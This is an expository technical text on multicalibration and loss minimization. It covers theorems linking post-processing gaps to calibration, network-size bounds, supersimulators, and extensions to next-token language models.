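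Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration and weak agnostic learning are essentially equally hard. A learner for the class makes the patching algorithm efficient, and an efficient multicalibration method would provide such a learner. Under standard assumptions, therefore, no efficient method can exist for classes rich enough to include certain cryptographic functions.

If a pseudorandom function determines the hidden halves from the previous section, a small program with the secret key built in can serve as an auditor with β = 0.5. One patch using this program removes the entire squared loss of 0.25, but training may never find that patch.

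### Calibration as the absence of a useful patch

We can also check whether any patch would still improve a trained predictor, without running the algorithm. A predictor has local loss optimality for a family of patches if no patch in the family lowers its expected loss by more than a small amount. By the lemma, if no patch lowers the squared loss by more than α, then no auditor's average exceeds √α. Conversely, if every auditor's average is small, no patch lowers the squared loss by much, because adding s · c with s between −1 and 1 lowers it by at most 2|β|, where β is the average for auditor c. Local loss optimality and multicalibration are therefore the same property, up to a square root. A predictor can have this property without being near the ground truth.

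In the paper with the staircase example, Błasiok and colleagues study this equivalence for ordinary calibration, where a patch may depend only on the prediction and is called post-processing. If any function of the prediction is allowed, then for every strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its loss. This is because the best single replacement for a prediction v is the actual frequency of the outcome among the cases that received v, and this frequency equals v only if the predictor is calibrated there.

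A network can't easily compute a function that jumps at many points, so their main theorem allows only smooth adjustments. An adjustment η is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two predictions never differ by more than the predictions themselves. The post-processing gap is the largest fall in squared loss from replacing f(x) with f(x) + η(f(x)) for such an η, with the results staying between 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of E[η(f(x)) · (y − f(x))] over 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. For every predictor and every data distribution,

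(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The left inequality is the loss-reduction lemma with η(f(x)) as the auditor. The right one follows from expanding the square, as before. Błasiok and colleagues give examples showing that neither constant can be improved.

One of the paper's examples also shows why smoothness matters. Two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for one and always 1 for the other. Predicting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 0.49 and 0.51, the expected calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49, because each prediction now belongs to a single input. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0049, and the post-processing gap to 0.0097. Changing 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 would remove the loss completely, but that adjustment isn't 1-Lipschitz, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

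For log loss, the adjustments act on the logits. They must again be 1-Lipschitz, and they may move a logit by at most 4. The matching calibration error uses functions of the logit that lie between −1 and 1 and change at most a quarter as fast as the logit. In nats, the theorem becomes

2 × (logit calibration error)² ≤ logit post-processing gap ≤ 4 × (logit calibration error).

The logit calibration error is never smaller than the smooth calibration error. So if no smooth adjustment of the logits lowers the log loss by more than 0.001 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most √0.0005, or about 0.022.

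The upper bound would not hold if the correction adjusted probabilities directly. Suppose two equally common inputs have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the predictor assigns them ε and 1 − ε. As ε approaches 0, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the log loss grows without limit, and so does how much a correction could reduce it.

The best logistic curve in the staircase example has a substantial gap. Multiplying all its logits by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't help, because the curve already has the best slope and offset. We can lower its log loss from 0.424 to about 0.384 nats by changing every logit between −1 and 1 to 0 and replacing each logit outside that range with twice its distance from the range, keeping its sign, so that 3 becomes 4. Predictions between 0.27 and 0.73 then become 0.5, which is the real frequency there. The patched curve is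 not a logistic curve, so minimizing the loss over logistic curves can't produce it.

### When the class already contains the patches

The class of all efficient algorithms doesn't have this problem. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, study it to assign probabilities to mathematical questions, such as whether 7614829 is prime. The answer is fixed (it isn't prime, because it equals 271 × 28099), but someone who can only do quick mental arithmetic might reasonably estimate a 22% chance that it is. They consider an estimator whose squared error is within ε of the lowest that any polynomial-time algorithm achieves, where ε shrinks as the problems get larger.

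The June 2019 revision of their paper proves that the errors of such an estimator are nearly uncorrelated with every efficient test, including any that takes the estimate as input. The correlation is at most of order √ε, under a technical condition on how much extra information the algorithms may store for each problem size. This is multicalibration with all efficient algorithms as auditors. The proof subtracts a small multiple of the test from the estimate, as in the loss-reduction lemma. The patched estimator is still efficient, so it is among the estimators the original was already compared with. Kosoy and Appel compare this result to the geometric fact that the line from a point to the nearest point of a plane is perpendicular to the plane.

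Patching a network of fixed size produces a slightly larger network, which may lie outside the class. The network-size theorem in the next section deals with this increase in size.

### What is proved about trained networks

Błasiok and colleagues propose three reasons why large networks may nevertheless have a small post-processing gap. The simplest is that developers of the best available models have presumably already made the easy improvements. A few extra layers can compute a smooth function of the logit, so if such a function would noticeably lower the loss on new data, a developer could add the layers and continue training.

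In the formal version of this idea, a developer compares the best predictor of a given complexity with the best one that is slightly more complex, and moves to the larger one as long as the loss falls by more than α. For squared loss, this procedure stops within 1/α rounds at a predictor with a post-processing gap of at most α. The proof assumes that the developer can find the exact minimum of the loss at every size, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

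Another proposed reason starts from regularization, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss. Suppose the class contains every smooth post-processing of its members, and post-processing raises the complexity by at most 1. If the penalty is λ times the complexity, the minimizer of the regularized loss has a squared-loss gap of at most λ. Otherwise some post-processing would lower the loss by more than λ while raising the penalty by at most λ, so the regularized loss would fall below its minimum. This is a theorem, but applying it to ordinary training depends on a conjecture called the implicit regularization hypothesis. It holds that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, behaves as if it were minimizing a loss with some complexity penalty. Nobody has identified the exact penalty.

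The third reason is a conjecture about gradient descent, which Błasiok and colleagues describe as speculative. A deep network may need only a simple parameter update to compute a post-processed version of its current output. If so, gradient descent would have found that update by the end of training. A gradient of zero isn't enough to establish this, because it only rules out lowering the loss through small changes to the parameters, and useful post-processing may require a large change.

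The link between the gap and calibration is proved for every predictor when there are two possible outcomes, but the claim that gradient descent makes the gap small for real networks is unproved. Błasiok and colleagues add that a proof would first have to specify which networks, training settings and data it covers. The argument from extra layers is fairly persuasive for ordinary calibration, since a large network can easily compute a smooth function of one number. It is weaker for groups, because the extra layers would also have to recognize the group.

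### Results for specific training methods

The theorem about regularization assumes unlimited data and an abstract penalty. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace these with a finite training set and a standard penalty, λ times the squared norm of the predictor. If the class contains its own smooth post-processings, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most

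√(λ + optimization error),

where the optimization error is the distance between the objective that training reached and its minimum. With λ = 0.0001 and an optimization error of 0.0003, the bound is 0.02. For new data, they add a term for the richness of the class and one for sampling error. Choosing λ therefore involves a trade-off, since a smaller penalty tightens the first part of the bound but permits more complicated predictors.

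Fujisawa and Futami also show how restrictive the assumption about the class is. For kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training cases, the assumption holds with one numerical input and a similarity measure called the Laplace kernel. It fails with several inputs or with the common Gaussian kernel, and for those cases they prove only a bound that shrinks more slowly as data accumulates. The case where the assumption holds mainly suits recalibration, where the single input is another model's score.

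*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) relates calibration to the gradient used in training. For log loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of a training case is the prediction minus the outcome. Together these derivatives form the functional gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each prediction could be adjusted freely. Smooth calibration error is the largest correlation between the negative of this gradient and a smooth function of the predictions, so a small functional gradient implies a small calibration error on the training data. However, the gradient is zero only if the model predicts every training outcome with certainty, and such a model usually does badly on new data. The paper therefore also bounds the difference between calibration error on training data and on new data, using the complexity of the class of predictors.

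They apply this to gradient boosting, which closely resembles the patching algorithm. In each round, gradient boosting fits a small decision tree to the current errors and adds a multiple of the tree's output to the logits, so the tree acts as the auditor. Their bound on the smooth calibration error decreases with the number of rounds.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on a two-layer network gives both good calibration and few classification errors. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as nearly linear in its parameters during training, and on an assumption about how cleanly the two outcomes separate. That setting is very different from that of a deep language model, which predicts among tens of thousands of tokens, many of them plausible in the same context.

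## How large must a network be for loss minimization to give multicalibration?

A multicalibrated predictor does well on many losses at once. Before 2023, theorists therefore had good reason to doubt that minimizing a single loss would produce one, unless the model class contained the ground truth.

The same estimate of the chance that someone has an infectious disease may decide whether they can go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and a mistake does much more harm at the nursing home. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Omnipredictors* to motivate predictors that work for many losses. A predictor is an omnipredictor for a class of decision rules and a family of losses if, for every loss in the family, choosing the best action as though its probabilities were true does nearly as well as the best rule in the class. They proved that every predictor that is multicalibrated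 for a class is an omnipredictor for that class and all convex losses that don't change too quickly with the action (Lipschitz losses).

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that needs only calibration and multiaccuracy and also covers non-convex losses. The umbrella example, with its penalties of 0.1 for an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for rain without one, shows why these two properties are enough. One person carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.1, and another whenever the air pressure is low. If the weather really followed the forecaster's probabilities, the person using the forecast would do at least as well, because they pick the cheaper action for each probability. When real weather replaces this simulated weather, the expected cost of either rule changes by

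E[(cost if it rains − cost if it stays dry) · (y − f(x))],

where both costs are for the action that the rule selects. The difference in costs is −0.1 with an umbrella and 0.9 without one, so it acts as an auditor's weight. For the forecast rule the weight depends only on f(x), and calibration keeps the change small. For the pressure rule it depends only on x, and multiaccuracy keeps the change small, provided that the auditors include this weight. So the forecast rule costs hardly more than the pressure rule in real weather too. The same argument works for other costs and other rules.

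A model that minimizes one loss usually can't be adjusted to minimize another. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule is to act when x₁ is at least x₂. If a missed case is twice as bad, the best rule is to act when 2x₁ is at least x₂. The boundaries of these two rules are lines with different slopes. No single linear function of x₁ and x₂ can produce both, since changing its threshold shifts the line without changing its slope. An omnipredictor for linear rules therefore has to come from a richer class than the linear rules.

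### The network-size theorem

Błasiok and colleagues showed in 2023 that minimizing loss over a larger class of neural networks is enough to give multicalibration, even if no network in the class is close to the ground truth. Each node in their networks is a ReLU, which computes max(0, w·a + b), where a is a list of inputs and outputs of earlier nodes, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of a network is its number of nodes.

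Fix any data distribution, an auditor size k and a number α > 0. The theorem states that for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every n-node network whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest that n nodes can reach is multicalibrated up to

√(α + ε)

for all auditors that a k-node network can compute. The exceptions are called unlucky sizes. At an unlucky size the best network may still be multicalibrated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

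The proof combines the loss-reduction lemma with a count of nodes. Suppose a k-node auditor c has average β on an n-node network f. The patched predictor clip(f(x) + β · c(x, f(x))) has a squared loss lower by at least β². Computing it takes the n nodes of f, the k nodes of c and two more nodes for the clipping, because

clip(z) = ReLU(z − ReLU(z − 1)).

For example, if z = 1.3, the inner node outputs 0.3 and the outer node outputs 1. The patched network therefore has n + k + 2 nodes.

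Now write OPT(n) for the lowest loss that n nodes can reach. It never rises with n, since a larger network can leave nodes unused. If f is within ε of OPT(n), then

β² ≤ OPT(n) + ε − OPT(n + k + 2).

So if adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best loss by at most α, then β² is at most α + ε, which is the guarantee. A size can therefore be unlucky only if adding those nodes lowers the best loss by more than α.

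This can't happen often, because the squared loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. In the sequence of sizes n, n + (k + 2), n + 2(k + 2) and so on, each unlucky size accounts for a separate drop in loss of more than α, so there are at most 1/α of them. Every size belongs to one of k + 2 such sequences, so there are at most (k + 2)/α unlucky sizes in total.

For example, take k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, and suppose the best loss drops from 0.20 to 0.15 when networks grow from 49,999 to 50,000 nodes. All sizes from 48,998 to 49,999 are then unlucky, because adding 1,002 nodes would bring them to at least 50,000. A hundred such drops, each slightly larger than 0.01, would take the loss from about 1 to about 0 and make about 100,200 sizes unlucky.

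### What the numbers mean for real sizes

With k = 1,000, there are at most 100,200 unlucky sizes for α = 0.01 and at most 10,020,000 for α = 0.0001. If training reaches the exact minimum, the tolerances are 0.1 and 0.01. Multicalibration up to 0.1 is weak because it allows the average prediction on half of the data to be off by 20 percentage points. With a tolerance of 0.01, this falls to 2 points.

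The bound on the number of unlucky sizes can be lowered by a factor of about four. A single node can output the constant 0.5, which has a squared loss of 0.25, so adding more nodes can reduce the loss by at most 0.25 instead of 1.

The theorem doesn't identify the unlucky sizes, which depend on the data. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this matters little if the size is partly random. If someone picks the size n at random between 1 and a billion, the probability of an unlucky size is at most about 1% even for α = 0.0001. But the argument needs a range much larger than the number of unlucky sizes. With the same α, every size up to a million nodes could be unlucky under the theorem.

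These are numbers of nodes, but people usually describe models by their number of parameters, which is much larger. For example, a network with 1,000 fully connected layers of 10,000 nodes each has 10 million nodes and about 100 billion weights. So a model with billions of parameters may be too small for the theorem to give a tolerance of 0.01 against auditors with 1,000 nodes.

A penalty on size removes the unlucky sizes. Suppose the developer chooses both the network and its size to minimize

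squared loss + αn/(k + 2).

Patching adds α to the penalty. By the regularization argument from the previous section, β² is therefore again at most α + ε for any network within ε of the minimum of this sum, whatever its size. The chosen network never needs more than (k + 2)/α nodes, because beyond that the penalty alone exceeds 1. Błasiok and colleagues justify such a penalty by noting that each additional node makes the model more expensive to run. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the developer would have to add a node whenever doing so lowers the squared loss by more than about 0.00001.

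A network may need about k/γ² nodes to be multicalibrated up to γ against auditors with k nodes. If γ = 0.01, that is 10,000 times as many nodes as each auditor has.

For log loss the argument is nearly the same. Log loss has no upper limit, but the constant prediction 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the best loss can fall by at most that much. The patch acts on the logit and needs no clipping, so it costs k + 1 nodes. There are at most 0.693 · (k + 1)/α unlucky sizes, and the tolerance is √((α + ε)/2), with α and ε in nats. For auditors with 1,000 nodes and a network at the exact minimum, the original bounds are:

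| Tolerance | Unlucky sizes, squared loss | Unlucky sizes, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 100,200 | at most 34,692 |
| 0.01 | at most 10,020,000 | at most 3,469,201 |

### Can there really be that many unlucky sizes?

The only fact about neural networks that the proof uses is that patching one makes it larger by a fixed amount. Błasiok and colleagues therefore state the theorem for any growing sequence of model classes with this property. They also show that for one such sequence, the number of unlucky sizes is not much smaller than the bound.

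The models in this sequence are juntas, functions that depend on only a limited number of their inputs, and a model's size here is the number of inputs it uses. Suppose 10,001 people vote yes or no in a referendum by each tossing a fair coin, and the outcome y is 1 if yes wins. A predictor estimates the probability that yes wins from 9,900 of the votes. An auditor uses only the other 101 votes and gives weight 1 if most of them are yes and −1 otherwise.

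The prediction is independent of these 101 votes, so it contributes nothing to the auditor's average. The outcome does depend on them slightly. For k unread votes out of m, Błasiok and colleagues show that the auditor's average exceeds

(1/π) · √(k/m),

which is about 0.032 here. The predictor therefore fails even multiaccuracy at that tolerance, however well it uses the votes it reads. The same is true of a predictor that reads fewer votes, so all 9,901 sizes from 0 to 9,900 are unlucky. The general bound for this tolerance allows about 98,700, only ten times as many.

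The example also shows that unlucky sizes can fill the whole range up to the point where the model reads nearly all of its input. The example doesn't carry over to neural networks, because two ReLU nodes can compute the majority exactly by adding up the votes and clipping the result. Błasiok and colleagues say that a better bound for networks would have to use some property of them besides the fact that patches fit into larger networks. Nobody has shown whether such a bound exists.

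### What the theorem assumes about training

The guarantee applies to any network whose loss is close to the lowest possible for its size, regardless of how it was trained. A small α doesn't help if training stops early. With α = 0.0001 and a squared loss 0.01 above the minimum, the tolerance is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 at the minimum.

For some data, no efficient method can get close to the minimum loss. When a pseudorandom function determines the hidden halves, efficient training ends near a squared loss of 0.25, although a network with the secret key built in would reach 0. The theorem still holds but gives no useful guarantee for the trained network.

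The proof doesn't cover gradient descent, which may stop at a point where no small change of the parameters reduces the loss. Such a point still provides a weaker guarantee. For log loss, the derivative with respect to a weight in the last layer is the average product of f(x) − y and the feature that the weight multiplies. When all these derivatives are zero, the errors are uncorrelated with every feature in the last hidden layer, so the network is multiaccurate for auditors that are weighted sums of those features. Błasiok and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou with showing this for networks whose last layer is retrained on log loss. This guarantee covers only features that the network already computes, and only auditors that don't use the prediction.

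The theorem also assumes unlimited data, since it uses the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues think the known bounds on the difference between training loss and expected loss are too loose to describe real networks. This matters less for language models trained in a single pass.

It is also unclear which k applies to a given model. Błasiok and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing it. Their proof does, however, give a bound for one network at a time, without any reference to unlucky sizes. For log loss, no auditor with k nodes can have an average above

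√((L(f) − OPT(n + k + 1))/2),

where L(f) is the network's own expected loss and OPT is now the lowest log loss. If k + 1 additional nodes could bring the loss at most 0.02 nats below the network's own, every such auditor's average is at most 0.1.

A developer can estimate L(f) from new text, but not OPT. Training a larger model gives only an upper bound on the lowest loss possible at its size. If the larger model barely improves on f, that is some evidence, but not proof, that f has no large errors on groups that small auditors can recognize. A better-trained model of the larger size might improve on f much more.

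### How large a predictor has to be to pass stronger tests

Dwork and colleagues answer a related question, which is how large a predictor must be to achieve outcome indistinguishability against all tests of a given size. They measure size by the number of logic gates in a circuit. If the tests have s gates and see the case, the outcome and the prediction, some predictor with O(s/ε²) gates, meaning at most a fixed multiple of s/ε², passes them all to within ε. This holds however complicated the ground truth is, because patching stops after about 1/ε² rounds and each round adds about s gates.

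This matches the k/γ² nodes from the network theorem. Dwork and colleagues show that patching can build a good predictor of roughly this size. Under the network theorem, a predictor with the lowest loss is also good for most network sizes.

Tests that may query the predictor on other cases are much harder to pass. If a test makes q queries, a patch based on it must compute the predictor's answer to each one. The new circuit therefore contains about q copies of the old one, so each round multiplies the size by about q instead of adding a fixed amount. This gives a bound of s · q^O(1/ε²) gates. For ε = 0.1 and two queries, ignoring constants, 100 rounds multiply the size by 2^100, or about 10^30. Tests that read the predictor's code can grow with the length of that code, which makes the bound doubly exponential in 1/ε².

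Some of this growth is unavoidable if counting cliques is as hard as most theorists believe. The best known methods take time that grows as a power of d, the number of points in the graph, with an exponent proportional to the size of the clique. Dwork and colleagues show that, if no method does substantially better, some outcomes require a predictor with a running time of about d^(c/ε) for a constant c, although each test takes only about d³ steps. They also show, under the weaker assumption that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no efficient randomized algorithm, that for some outcomes no efficient predictor passes every efficient test with queries. However, this result requires the permitted advantage to shrink as the inputs get longer, and the outcomes take exponential time to generate.

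For the same reason, the network theorem doesn't extend to tests with queries. If an auditor uses only f(x), the patch can reuse the existing network's output and adds k + 2 nodes. If the auditor also uses the model's prediction on a paraphrase of x, the patch must include another copy of the whole network.

### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

The predictor is larger than the tests in all these bounds, and there was reason to think it must be. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan showed that, for any simulator size, one can construct a target function slightly too complex for simulators of that size. Every such simulator is nearly uncorrelated with the target, but a test somewhat larger than the simulator can compute the target and so distinguish the two.

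In this construction the target depends on the size of the simulator. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala fix the target first. For every target, there is a size s and a simulator of that size such that no test with up to s^100 gates can distinguish the simulator from the target with an advantage above 0.1. They call it a supersimulator. The exponent 100 can be any fixed number.

The proof can use the same kind of counting as the network theorem. It starts with a small simulator of size s. If some test with up to s^100 gates can tell the simulator from the target, adding that test as a patch lowers the squared loss by about ε² and raises the size to about s^100. For ε = 0.1, the loss can fall by that amount only about 100 times, so at some point no test of the permitted size succeeds. Dwork and Tankala point out the connection, noting that accuracy can't make many large jumps as the size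 varies.

In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2026) trace the result back to the 2020 construction for tests that read the predictor's code. These tests take the predictor's whole code as input, so they must be larger than the predictor, and a predictor that passes them is already a supersimulator. Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to characterize which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can test from a few samples.

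With n input bits, the guaranteed size s may be as large as n^(10^300), which is far too large to be practical. For any input shorter than 10^300 bits, this exceeds 2^n, the number of possible inputs, so a table listing the outcome for every input would be smaller. Still, the result shows that a predictor's guarantee needn't be limited to tests smaller than the predictor. A trained network may be calibrated on groups that only a larger network could recognize, but no theorem shows that this happens at a size chosen in advance.

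### Methods that can be run

Nobody can minimize a loss exactly over all networks of a given size. Two recent papers obtain multicalibration by minimizing a loss over simpler classes, for which good software exists.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) adds a sum of small decision trees to the output of any trained predictor, fitting the trees to minimize squared loss. Each tree splits the cases twice, once by whether the original prediction is above some threshold and once by membership in one of a given list of groups. Sums of such trees can apply a different correction to each combination of prediction and group, as multicalibration requires.

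One difficulty is that the corrections change the predictions, and multicalibration concerns the new ones. Jin and colleagues therefore assume what they call loss saturation, that running the same procedure again on the corrected predictor would lower the loss by at most a small amount ε_loss. They prove that the multicalibration error, after rounding the predictions to a finite set of values, is then at most

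√(ε_loss + ε_round),

where ε_round is the squared loss that the rounding adds. This is the argument from the network theorem with a different reason why a patch can't help much. For networks the reason is a count of sizes, and for trees it is an assumption that anyone can check by running the procedure twice.

They checked it on six tasks, including classifying skin lesions, detecting toxic comments and predicting income. The largest improvement from a second run, on income prediction, was 0.0001, which corresponds to an error of 0.01 before rounding. On two tasks the second run slightly raised the loss on test data. These measurements used an imperfect optimizer, so the true ε_loss could be larger.

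Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the original predictor contains no information. In the previous section's example of overlapping groups, the outcome has probability 0.9 for cases in both A and B and 0.5 for all others. If the original prediction is the same for every case, splitting by it does nothing, and the trees can only add one correction for A and another for B. Their best predictions are 0.8 in the overlap, 0.6 in exactly one group and 0.4 in neither, so every prediction is off by 0.1. A second run can use the new predictions to tell the overlap from the rest. This removes all the errors and lowers the squared loss by 0.01.

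*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyzes a method that repeats such runs. In each round, the learner takes the previous prediction as an extra feature and fits a new predictor to minimize squared loss. The method stops when a round reduces the loss by less than a set amount.

The guarantee depends on which updates the learner can express. Let b(x) be an auditor that sees only the input. If the learner can add any multiple of b(x) to the previous prediction, the final predictor is multiaccurate. If it can also restrict the update to cases whose previous prediction lies in a given interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated after rounding.

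More flexible updates make the stopping rule less demanding. Suppose we divide the predictions into 100 intervals and want a multicalibration error of at most 0.02, for auditors with values between −1 and 1. Rounding accounts for up to 0.01, which leaves 0.01 for the errors in the intervals. If each update can change only one interval, these errors may add up, so each has to be below 0.0001. The method must then continue until no update lowers the loss by more than 0.00000001. If an update can raise some intervals and lower others at once, the method can stop when no update lowers the loss by more than 0.0001. However, this richer class of updates needs more data to learn reliably.

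Both methods require someone to specify the groups, or a class of auditors, before the correction starts. The network theorem needs no such list, because its auditors are all networks with k nodes. But as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note, the theorem doesn't identify the k for which a particular network has the guarantee.

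## Does the guarantee extend from single predictions to generated text?

A language model writes a passage by drawing one token from its probabilities, adding it to the context and drawing again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if every next-token probability were exactly right, every passage would appear with the right frequency. Multicalibration guarantees only that next-token probabilities are right on average over groups that small auditors can recognize, and passages can still appear with the wrong frequencies when those averages are right.

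A trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it, is a simple example. Suppose a text consists of the sentences "dog next door barks" and "dogs next door bark", equally often. To predict the verb, the model uses only "next door", so it gives "barks" and "bark" 50% each. These probabilities are correct on average, because each verb follows "next door" half of the time. The generated text therefore passes a test that checks each token together with the two before it. But a test that checks four tokens can detect a singular noun with a plural verb, or the reverse, in half of the generated sentences and in none of the real ones. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes the same point about trigram models and grammatical text in general.

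The trigram model fails because the noun falls outside its context, but a model with access to the whole context can have a similar problem. In another example from Cao and Vempala, the prompt is a logical formula and the continuation assigns "true" or "false" to each variable to make the formula true. A finished assignment is quick to check, but judging whether the first value is a good start may require solving the whole problem, which can be extremely hard. So a model might pass every small test of a single token and still fail a small test of the complete answer.

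### Earlier work on whole texts

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared language models' perplexity on their own output with their perplexity on real text. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally plausible next words. A model with the true probabilities would have the same perplexity on both. OpenAI's GPT-2 transformer had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own output. The other three models they tested also had higher perplexity on their own output, with the best of them rising from 28.1 to 34.7.

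They also proved that a correction exists. For any numerical property f of a whole text, the correction multiplies the model's probability for each text by e^(αf) and rescales so the probabilities still sum to 1, using the single number α that minimizes log loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to α is zero, which happens exactly when the average of f is the same for generated and real text. If the averages originally differed by g and the variance of f never exceeds σ², the loss-reduction lemma applied to whole texts shows that the correction lowers the log loss of a whole text by at least g²/(2σ²). When f is the text's log probability under the model, the correction removes the drift and also lowers perplexity on real text.

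The rescaling is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible text. Braverman and colleagues therefore also propose a correction that needs less computation, which adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. In their experiment with an LSTM, an older type of language model, entropy-rate calibration lowered the perplexity of the generated text by about 20 points. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) still find the drift in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

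A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a distinguisher, which is trained to tell the generator's output from real examples. GANs worked well for images, but for text they never performed as well as models trained to minimize log loss. In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue that the two methods have nearly the same goal for text, provided that the model class is rich enough.

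The paper's example of a class that is too limited models people's ages as uniform between 0 and some maximum m. If m is below the age of the oldest living person, 119 at the time, the model gives that person's age probability zero, so its log loss is infinite. Minimizing log loss therefore selects m = 119, which makes about 17% of the simulated people 100 or older. A smaller m would produce ages that are much harder to distinguish from those of the real population.

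The conflict does not arise for log-linear models, in which the probability of a text is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of features. The derivatives are again zero at the minimum of the loss, so every feature has the same average on generated and real text, and none can serve as a distinguisher.

For other models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a version of the patching algorithm whose distinguishers compare the model's next token with the real one. It runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the largest advantage that may remain. Comparing only one token keeps the algorithm efficient because rescaling then requires a sum over the vocabulary instead of over all texts. However, someone has to supply a distinguisher at every step.

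### Tests that read k tokens

Cao and Vempala extend this approach to passages of k tokens and show that minimizing the loss can replace the search for distinguishers. Their next-k-token distinguisher is a test d that takes the text up to some position and the k tokens that follow, and outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 if the k tokens contain a grammatical error or a wrong step in a calculation.

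The model continues a real document from some position by writing k tokens. The test's advantage a is how often it answers 1 for these tokens minus how often it answers 1 for the k tokens that really come next, averaged over documents and over all positions in them. If a is negative, the opposite test, which swaps 0 and 1, has a positive advantage of the same size. A model is indistinguishable up to ε if no test in the stated class has an advantage above ε.

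Real text can contain errors too. If 3% of the calculations in the training data are wrong, a model that passes the test makes mistakes at roughly that rate.

Two features weaken this definition. The test doesn't receive the model's probabilities, so with k = 1 the requirement corresponds to multiaccuracy, not multicalibration. The advantage is also an average over all positions, so a test that can output 1 for only 1% of prefixes has an advantage of at most 0.01, however badly the model continues those prefixes.

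### Turning a test into a lower loss

Suppose a test d has advantage a. Cao and Vempala patch the model by making the continuations that the test flags less likely:

new probability of a block = old probability × e^(−a·d) / Z.

A block is a run of k tokens. The factor e^(−a·d) is e^(−a) for flagged blocks and 1 for all others, and Z rescales the probabilities after each prefix so they sum to 1.

To see why this lowers the loss, write q₁ for the chance that the test flags the model's continuation of a given prefix, and p₁ for the chance that it flags the real one. The patch changes the expected log loss of the block by

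a·p₁ + ln Z, where Z = 1 − q₁ + q₁e^(−a).

Since ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−a) ≤ 1 − a + a²/2, we have ln Z ≤ −a·q₁ + a²/2. The change in loss is therefore at most −a(q₁ − p₁) + a²/2. If q₁ − p₁ averages at least a over the patched blocks, the loss falls by at least a²/2 nats per block.

It remains to choose the blocks, which must not overlap. There are k ways to cut a document into consecutive blocks of k tokens, depending on where the first one starts. The advantage is an average over all positions, so for at least one of these k ways the average over its own blocks is at least a. A document of n tokens contains at least n/(2k) such blocks, so its total loss falls by at least a²n/(4k). Per token, this is

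a²/(4k) nats.

The result does not depend on document length because the patch changes every block. If the patch changed only one block per document, the gain per token would shrink as documents got longer.

Suppose a model makes a grammatical error in 20% of its ten-token continuations and real text contains none. The test for errors has a = 0.2. The patch multiplies the probability of each flawed continuation by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and after rescaling, flawed continuations make up 17% of the model's output. The loss falls by 0.037 nats per continuation, or 0.0037 per token, compared with the 0.001 per token that the formula guarantees. Because some errors remain, the test still has an advantage and can be used to construct another patch.

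### Why the patched model takes so long to run

The patched model still has to write one token at a time, so it must predict the test's result before the block is complete. For each candidate token, it averages the factor e^(−a·d) over every way the original model could finish the block. It multiplies the token's probability by this average, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example with the dogs, this lowers the probability of "bark" after "dog next door".

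With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are up to V^k blocks of k tokens, and the patched model needs the original model's probabilities for all of them. A patched network without loops would therefore need many copies of the original network, as it would with auditors that query the predictor.

Cao and Vempala avoid copying the network by using recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and stores information for later in a set of memory nodes. It can also run the same nodes many times before the next token. The patched network saves its memory at the start of a block, processes one possible continuation, then restores the saved memory before processing another. It therefore needs a second set of memory nodes but not a second copy of the network.

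Each patch adds the nodes of the test, a second set of memory nodes for both the model and the test, and 7k + 25 nodes for counting and bookkeeping. The memory grows by a fixed amount per patch, so after m patches the size of the network is roughly proportional to m². The running time grows much faster, because each patch multiplies it by more than V^k.

### Minimizing the loss at two sizes

The proof uses the patch to show that a suitable network exists, but nobody needs to build it. Cao and Vempala define a sequence of network sizes, each large enough to hold any network of the previous size plus one patch. The limits on memory nodes and running time grow in the same way. The procedure picks a starting size at random from a long stretch of this sequence, then finds the network with the lowest log loss at that size and at the next size up. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k) between the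 two, it returns the smaller network. Otherwise it continues with larger sizes.

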